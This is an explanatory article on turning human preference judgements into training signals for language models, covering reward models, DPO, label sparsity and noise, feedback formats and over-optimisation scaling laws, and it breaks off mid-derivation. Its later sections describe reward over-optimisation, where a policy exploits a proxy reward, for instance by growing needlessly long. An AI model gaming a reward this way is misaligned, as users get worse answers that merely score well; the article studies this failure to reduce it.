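# Human feedback signals for training language models: sparsity, noise and design

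## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to score any answer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method suits tasks where most readers can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one.

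A language model needs a step like this because its first and longest training, on predicting the next word of a huge body of text, only makes it good at continuing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and other later training, answered in two sentences.

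### From one choice to a changed model

In one of Lambert's example prompts, a person is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The model being trained already answers like an assistant because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. One response might briskly tell the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another might acknowledge the stress, then suggest one quick run-through and choosing a point or two for the audience to remember.

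An *annotator*, a person whom developers pay or ask to judge responses, reads both responses and chooses the warmer one. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the choice make up a *preference pair*. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book's web edition, that the chosen response need only be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

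Annotators can read only a tiny share of what the policy will produce, so developers train a stand-in for them. This *reward model* usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the layer that outputs next-token probabilities swapped for one that outputs a single number. At first the numbers mean nothing. Fitting them to people's choices takes an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$:

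$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the warm response scores 1 point above the brisk one, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers it. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point gap gives 95%.

Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

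$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Say the reward model starts out with the brisk response 1 point ahead. It then gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. With the warm response 1 point ahead the loss would be 0.31. The wrong ordering also pulls on the model's parameters about 2.7 times as hard as the right one, so training spends most of its effort on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Note that only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

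The last step needs prompts but no annotators. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to run freely, this would end in over-optimisation, with the score still rising while the answers get worse, because the reward model is only reliable on text resembling what annotators judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. The policy $\pi$ maximises

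$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood at the start. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses that the current policy produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. If a response is now ten times as probable as at the start, that logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$ the change costs 0.23 of reward, and it pays only if the response scores at least that much better. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as working out how to spend a "KL budget", or *divergence budget*: a limited distance from the starting point, which one would like to spend on real improvements.

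The annotator's one choice has thus altered how the model answers prompts that the annotator never saw. How well this works depends on whether the reward model learned from the pair to favour sympathy, practical advice or simply greater length.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), that drops the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the policy that best solves the penalised problem above gives each response its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for each prompt. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, plus that constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

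$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

which developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs, without sampling new responses along the way. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the longer procedure on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

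### From Reddit summaries to the recipes of 2026

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning a goal from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents on Atari games. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the full procedure to summarising Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same three steps to general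 requests to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, and people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same method with small changes.

Leading developers no longer follow that recipe. Much of their reinforcement learning now uses *verifiable rewards*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a scoring function returns a positive reward when an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, which works for mathematics and code and makes a reward model optional. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, say that the shift began with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and that the trend in 2026 is to train many specialist models and merge them into one. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects'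 *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert judged that some human preference data is probably still in use, that synthetic data has a much bigger role, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers added that DPO has been disappearing from the leading recipes. These are informed guesses, because the largest developers do not publish the proportions, and Lambert says the exact balance between human judgements and *AI feedback* (judgements that a language model makes in place of a person) is unknown.

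Human judgement still matters most for questions that no program can answer, such as whether the panicking presenter got a good reply. Lambert sees preference training as mainly for matters of this kind, including style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

### How little the labels cover

People who work on RLHF often call its feedback sparse, and they can mean several things by it.

Human feedback covers very few of the possible responses. A 30-token summary from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{141}$ possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and 64,832 comparisons cover a tiny, uneven part of the rest. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the 2020 work, describes the reward model as only a proxy for human preferences, because it had seen a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

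Feedback can also be sparse in content. A choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, however long the texts are. In an early project that Lambert describes, annotators marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a binary choice before training the reward model. Rankings provide less information than the number of pairs suggests. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but contains only about 18 bits, because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must rank above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together.

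Sparse labels make it hard to work out which part of a response led to the judgement, a problem called *credit assignment*. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the model received a single reward for the entire summary. If a response has a kind opening and bad advice in the middle, one number covers both.

Feedback can also be sparse in time. Training changes the policy, so its responses drift away from the ones that annotators judged, and old labels become a poorer guide to new behaviour. Lambert reports a widely held view that preference data works best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one, though he says the need for this is poorly documented. A developer with a million old comparisons may therefore still be short of recent ones. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were of responses from policies that had not yet gone through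 reinforcement learning.

### Noise, disagreement and bias

If a second annotator picks the brisk reply to the panicking presenter, the data will show only a contradiction. The disagreement could have at least three causes, which need different treatment.

One annotator may have made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button, which a careful second look would correct.

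The two replies may also be about equally good, so that either choice is close to a coin toss. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two versions of an answer with almost the same content. The Bradley–Terry model predicts inconsistent labels on such a pair, even from careful annotators, because a reward gap near zero means a probability near 50%. A split vote should therefore be read as a sign that the gap is small.

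Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. One likes sympathy, another finds it cloying, and both would make the same choices tomorrow. A single reward score can't represent this difference. If 70% of people always prefer the warm reply and 30% always prefer the brisk one, the pooled labels look exactly as they would if everyone shared one preference, with a reward gap of 0.85, but chose somewhat inconsistently. The reward model scores the warm reply higher, and training moves the policy towards warm replies for everyone, including the people who prefer brisk ones.

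With one label per pair, nobody can tell these cases apart. Only one contractor labelled most of the InstructGPT comparisons, because of cost, even though the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that several labels per example would help to locate the disagreements, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority.

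The Bradley–Terry model has another weakness that careful labelling can't fix. It represents preferences with a single score, but *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists ways in which preferences violate the conditions for doing this. They change over time, depend on context and framing, and can be cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match those preferences. Some of the apparent noise in the data therefore arises because a single score is only a convenient approximation of people's preferences.

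*Label noise*, in the strict sense, is random error, and more labels average it out. If each annotator independently gets a pair wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. *Systematic bias* shifts many judgements in the same direction, so more labels of the same kind only reinforce it. If 60% of annotators prefer a longer but worse response, a majority vote of nine picks that response 73% of the time, more often than a single annotator would.

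Instructions to annotators can bias the training signal. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the hedging by telling annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

Length is the best-documented case in the early work. OpenAI reported that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models drifted to the longest length allowed. Adjusting for length cut the preference for the largest model's summaries over human-written ones from 70% to 65%. Some of this preference for length is reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports a separate test in which annotators edited summaries to improve them.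 Where the edits also shortened the text, other people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so on these summaries the reward model favoured longer text more strongly than people did.

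## Choosing what to ask people for

An annotator who has read both replies to the panicking presenter can tell the developer more than which one they prefer. They could say how much better it is, score each reply on a scale, highlight the sentence that put them off, explain the problem in writing, or fix it themselves. A developer who records only the choice loses all of this, despite having already paid for the reading, which is often the slowest part of the work.

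Timings from two projects suggest that the extra questions can add little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to judge pairs of long answers to hard questions about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked, with reasons, raised this to 455 seconds, an increase of 9%. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators to put a price on the improvement from one response to another, which the annotators estimated made each judgement 6–10% slower. With replies as short as the presenter's, the extra questions would probably take a larger share of the time.

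| Request | What the learner finds out | Work for the annotator | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which is better | Read both | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) loss on the difference in reward |
| Rating | How good one response is on a fixed scale | Read one and apply a steady standard | Squared error between the predicted and the actual rating |
| Strength of preference | Which is better, and by how much | Read both, then pick a category or an amount (6–10% slower for amounts) | A weight or margin in the logistic loss, or a target for the difference in reward |
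| Marked passages | Which parts are good or bad | Read both and highlight (9% slower) | A model rewrites the bad passages, and the rewrites form new preference pairs |
| Written critique | What is wrong, and why | Write several sentences | A model learns to write such critiques |
| Edit | What a better version looks like | Rewrite part of the response | A model learns to imitate the edit, or to prefer it to the original |

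Most entries in the last column are forms of squared error on a number, logistic loss on a pair, or imitation of text. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models learn better from one form of feedback than from others. They simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, for ten control tasks such as walking and motorway driving. All six could train competitive reward models, and the best kind depended on the task. But a program generated this feedback from the true reward, so the results don't show which questions people answer well.

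### Ratings against choices

Someone who rates a warm reply 6 and a brisk one 5 would presumably also choose the warm one in a direct comparison. If so, ratings would provide all the information that choices do. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. One group of 13 annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same responses in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons on 500 pairs.

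The two sets of verdicts disagreed about 60% of the time. If they had been unrelated, with the same proportions of wins and ties, they would have disagreed 67% of the time.

However, the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Ratings produced more ties than direct comparison (41% of pairs against 31%), presumably because two responses can both deserve a 6 while one is still slightly better. Some of the disagreement would have appeared even if everyone had used the same method. When Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The 60% disagreement therefore reflects ordinary noise and differences between two groups of people, as well as the effect of the question.

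The question itself does seem to have some effect. In one example, annotators who compared two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them separately marked the dense response down heavily for departing from the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of both responses side by side, and these disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing both responses together may matter more than whether the annotator rates them or chooses between them.

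The choice between ratings and comparisons also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then evaluated the picks against a stronger model's answers. When the judges compared responses directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained one by 5.0. A developer who evaluates a model with the same kind of question used to train it should therefore expect an inflated result.

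Comparing ratings with preferences fairly requires both kinds of label on the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs with too much disagreement, which left 7,118 pairs.

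Here the two forms agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues found much less agreement, probably in large part because of the procedure: here the same people gave both answers in one sitting, and the averaging removed outliers. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where the two had equal helpfulness ratings, so direct comparison picked up differences that were too small for the five-point scale.

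The stated strength of a preference can enter the Bradley–Terry loss in two ways. Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let $\Delta$ be the preferred response's reward minus the other's. The two versions are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose an annotator rated the warm reply much better, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other reply. The ordinary loss is 0.31. The scaled loss is three times that, 0.94, as if the pair had appeared in the data three times. The margin loss is 2.13, and it keeps pushing the rewards apart until the gap is well above 3.

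To compare the methods, the researchers used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a good response above a worse one. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives these overall scores:

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
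| Choices with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons performed about equally well once the loss made good use of preference strength, and combining them did slightly better than either alone. These differences are too small to settle with one benchmark, but they give little reason to treat the choice between ratings and comparisons as the main decision, and a developer can ask for both.

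The resulting reward models do have different uses. A model trained on ratings gives scores with a fixed meaning, such as 4 for "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard all training examples below a chosen score. This doesn't work with a Bradley–Terry model, because its scores have no fixed meaning. The best one in this project gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that training on rating scales with more points reduced toxicity more. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198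 for binary ones. The reduction from five-point ratings was 22% larger than the reduction from binary ratings.

However, everyone in this experiment answered on the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues made the coarser versions afterwards by merging categories, and also removed neutral answers for the binary version. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the toxicity. The experiment is good evidence against throwing away detail that people have already given, but much weaker evidence that asking them a yes/no question would have produced worse data, since they might have answered it faster or more consistently.

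### Which improvement matters more

Whitfill and Slocum argue that ratings and strengths of preference are necessary. They prove that no training method can reliably find the best model from choices between responses to single prompts alone, however many choices it has.

1. Training can't improve every answer at once. The divergence budget and the size of the network limit which models are reachable, so a gain on one prompt may cost something on another. In one DPO run that they tracked, average loss fell, but 27% of the validation prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.
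2. Which of the reachable models is best depends on how much each improvement matters compared with the others.
3. A choice between two responses to one prompt gives only the direction of the improvement. A collection of such choices contains nothing about how improvements on different prompts compare.

In their example, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of three prompts, and Model B has better spelling and style on the other two. If the correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, Model A is better by 99.6 overall, but the labels show one win for A and two for B.

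Even a cleverer algorithm can't give the medical prompt more weight without an assumption about what matters that did not come from the labels. The proof is essentially a comparison with a second developer, who might be making a tool for fiction writers and value the medical correction at 0.1 and each improvement in style at 0.2. This developer would label all three pairs the same way as the first, but B really is the better model for them. An algorithm that has only the labels must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the worse model.

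The proof assumes that annotators always pick the response they value more. Real annotators are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they pick each response to estimate how strongly they prefer it. If choice frequency reflected preference strength on the same scale for every prompt, enough repeated labels would show how improvements on different prompts compare, and the impossibility result would no longer apply.

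Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the percentage of people who prefer each response can't be calculated. This is not decisive, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs and can estimate how often people would disagree about pairs of a given kind. Their better reply is that the share of people who choose a response reflects how obvious the difference is, which need not match how important it is. Nearly everyone would pick a response without a glaring spelling mistake over one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would score the two improvements equally.

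Large reward gaps are also hard to measure in practice, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. A gap of 10 implies that about one label in 22,000 favors the lower-reward response, and no affordable dataset would have enough labels to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100.

The theorem covers only questions about one prompt at a time, so a developer could also get around it by showing annotators two improvements on different prompts and asking which matters more. Annotators would still make a simple choice, but their answers would give direct information about the trade-off. There is some related evidence that comparisons across prompts are useful. In experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), comparisons between responses to different prompts trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the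 responses to each prompt were very similar. However, the labels in those experiments seem to have come from a reward model instead of human annotators, and people may find it harder to compare a good recipe with a mediocre poem.

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask for an amount of money. Five annotators said how much they would pay to get one response instead of another, for over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and from a dataset released by Anthropic. If $w$ is the amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

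$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Money has an advantage over a rating scale because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, while a rating of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. The answers look sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's examples. Getting a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message was valued at 6.34, while getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

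But the annotators never paid, and people often overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary. Annotators also differ in how freely they spend. To correct for this, the researchers suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the labels' quality by training one model on the amounts and another on plain choices, then using each to predict held-out amounts. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower mean squared error. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts had added only noise. That doesn't follow, because the test strongly favours the model trained on amounts. Its training minimised the same kind of error on the same kind of data, while the other model was trained with DPO, whose rewards aren't in units of money. A model can order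 every pair correctly and still have a large squared error if its scores are ten times too big. A fairer test would rescale both models' scores first, or use both to predict something that neither was trained on.

Another of their experiments comes close to this. They took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. The result supports the theory, because the annotators gave their overall judgement separately. It also suggests that the failure in the medical example is fairly uncommon, at least with three ordinary prompts.

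Full-scale training on the real labels produced modest gains. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with choices). When the researchers weighted the pairs by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, amounts led 49.0% to 46.0%. On pairs that differed only in style, choices led 66.7% to 55.6%. This fits the theory, which predicts that using amounts improves answers on important pairs at the expense of style. In a separate experiment, amounts had a 50% advantage in reward, but a reward model both supplied noiseless preference strengths and graded the results, so we should not expect people's answers to do as well.

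### Finding the passage at fault

Prices and ratings both leave the problem of credit assignment, because they don't show which part of a reply earned the label. If a reply to the presenter opens kindly but then advises them to memorise the whole script overnight, a negative label counts against the kind opening as well as the advice. Given enough pairs, the reward model may learn from other replies that kind openings do well, but with few pairs it may not.

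A more direct approach is to compare the reply with a copy in which only the bad advice is different. The reason this helps is visible in the DPO loss, which depends on the probability of each whole response. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \,|\, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If two responses are identical up to the edited advice, their terms for the kind opening are equal and cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. The learning signal comes from the advice and the text after it.

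CH-Wang and colleagues made such pairs from passages that annotators had marked. The annotators read answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. In each answer, they marked an average of 4.7 passages they disliked and 0.5 they liked, and ticked reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The 277 answers produced 1,303 edits, and each edit gave a preference pair in which the version after the edit was preferred to the version before it.

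The researchers trained several copies of the model on different kinds of pairs. Four people then made 263 comparisons in all between the results on 40 new prompts. The scores below use the Elo rating system from chess.

| Training | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
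| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer against first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Single edits, reduced to match | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

A lead of 169 points over plain choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but the interval is very wide and barely excludes zero. The gap was larger and clearer, at 253 points, in 2,898 comparisons scored by an automated judge.

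The comparison wasn't quite even. The full set of edits had almost five times as many pairs as the plain choices, although this seems to have mattered little, since the model trained on the reduced set scored 1620. The models trained on rewrites had also first been fine-tuned to imitate the final rewrites, and the plain-choice model had not. That step didn't improve the score by itself (1377 against 1383), but it may have made the later training more effective. Training on plain choices after the same fine-tuning would have tested this.

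Isolating each passage in the loss also probably did not produce the gain. Training on pairs that contrasted the original answer with the final rewrite, which included every correction at once, worked about as well as training on single edits. The marks may have been useful mostly because they showed the rewriting model what to fix, which produced a better answer to train toward. In that case, the annotator and the rewriting model did most of the credit assignment before preference training began.

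Training with ordinary DPO on pairs that differ by a single edit sometimes made the model break down completely, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant of the loss designed for similar pairs. They also warn against reading too much into the number of pairs. Their procedure yields about ten pairs in the time a plain choice yields one, but a language model wrote most of those ten, and nobody checked that each edit was an improvement.

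### Critiques and edits

A written critique can give more information than a ticked checklist item, such as that the presenter has only one evening left. It is harder to use because neither of the reward losses accepts a paragraph of text as feedback.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose annotators had explained their choices, training a model to write out the reasons before naming the better response did not improve its score. A model trained to produce the full explanation and then the verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict. The researchers suspect that the model can infer why people prefer a response, and that this works better than copying their explanations. They had only about 6,600 examples with free-form reasons, and they caution that more structured explanations might give a different result.

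Critiques have done better as instructions for revising a response. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recruited over 7,000 annotators, who wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was and why. Other annotators then edited the responses to follow the critiques. The researchers trained one model to imitate the critiques and another to imitate the edits. In use, a third model drafts an answer, the critique model comments on it and the editing model revises it.

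The editing model at first left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique listed clear problems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the imitation loss, which counts every token equally. A human editor keeps most of the original text, so a model that copies everything gets most tokens right. The few words the editor changed have little influence on the total loss, which is a new kind of credit assignment failure. The researchers built preference pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged response or an edit that ignored the critique. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the editing model stopped returning responses unchanged.

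On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with a language model as judge, the system raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. It raised a stronger model only from 85.0 to 87.0. To test whether the critiques themselves helped, the researchers trained an editing model on the same edits without the critiques. With the stronger model's drafts, it scored 84.5, against 86.4 for the equivalent model with critiques, though each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the model without critiques did better, 67.4 against 64.4. If this pattern holds, developers should save written critiques for difficult tasks, where the annotator knows something the model would not have worked out.

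Editing takes a lot of mental effort, which is why CH-Wang and colleagues avoided asking for it. It also allows mistakes that choosing between responses doesn't. Some of the *HelpSteer3* editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought best, and their versions tended to be shorter, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. People who correct a chatbot's drafts in their daily work already have a reason to get the result right, but annotators have to be asked to do so and checked.

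## How many judgements to collect and how often

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a few thousand plain comparisons. Annotators liked warmth, so the reward model scores warm replies highly, and for a while the policy's replies to people like the panicking presenter improve. With further training, the policy can start writing four paragraphs of sympathy with no advice. No annotator saw a reply like that, so the labels contain no evidence against it. How soon this over-optimisation sets in depends largely on how many judgements the reward model has learned from.

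### A rising score and a worse answer

Measuring over-optimisation with real annotators is expensive because they have to judge new responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, and optimised against the smaller models with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and generates $n$ responses from it, then keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

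Both methods gave the same picture. The true reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model stops being a good guide. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective.) For best-of-n sampling with the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, and all of the gain is gone by $d = 4$.

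More labels raised the peak true score and narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, while training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

One reason is ordinary error. A reward model's score is the true reward plus some mistake, so the response with the highest score is partly good and partly lucky. If the true rewards and the mistakes are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real share of the apparent gain is

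$$\frac{\text{variance of true rewards}}{\text{variance of true rewards} + \text{variance of mistakes}}$$

Fewer labels generally mean larger errors in the estimated rewards and slower progress. When those errors vary as much as the true rewards, half of the apparent gain is not real.

But errors of this kind would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving outside the range of answers that the labels cover. If longer answers were always better among the judged responses, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long. A small dataset presumably makes this more likely, since it contains fewer examples that could contradict the pattern.

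The divergence penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

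Outside a simulation, no one has the true reward to compare against. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a simple partial check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and watched its score on the other. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples and then separated. This catches mistakes specific to one half of the data. If annotators in both halves favour long answers, both reward models will score long answers highly and the check will miss the bias.

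### What ten times as many labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since derived one. The improvement that training can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the divergence budget and the logarithm is the natural one. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

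They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ is the share of responses relevant to that prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards and gets the average. The gain $\Delta$ is how far above average the trained policy scores, and it can never exceed

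$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from the divergence budget is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. To score far above average, a policy has to concentrate on rare responses, and making rare responses common uses up divergence. Best-of-n sampling shows the exchange rate. Picking the best of $n$ responses has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$ for large $n$, so a budget of 5 pays for the best of about 400. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, because very high values are so rare. The proof covers every possible policy, using an inequality that holds for any positive number $t$:

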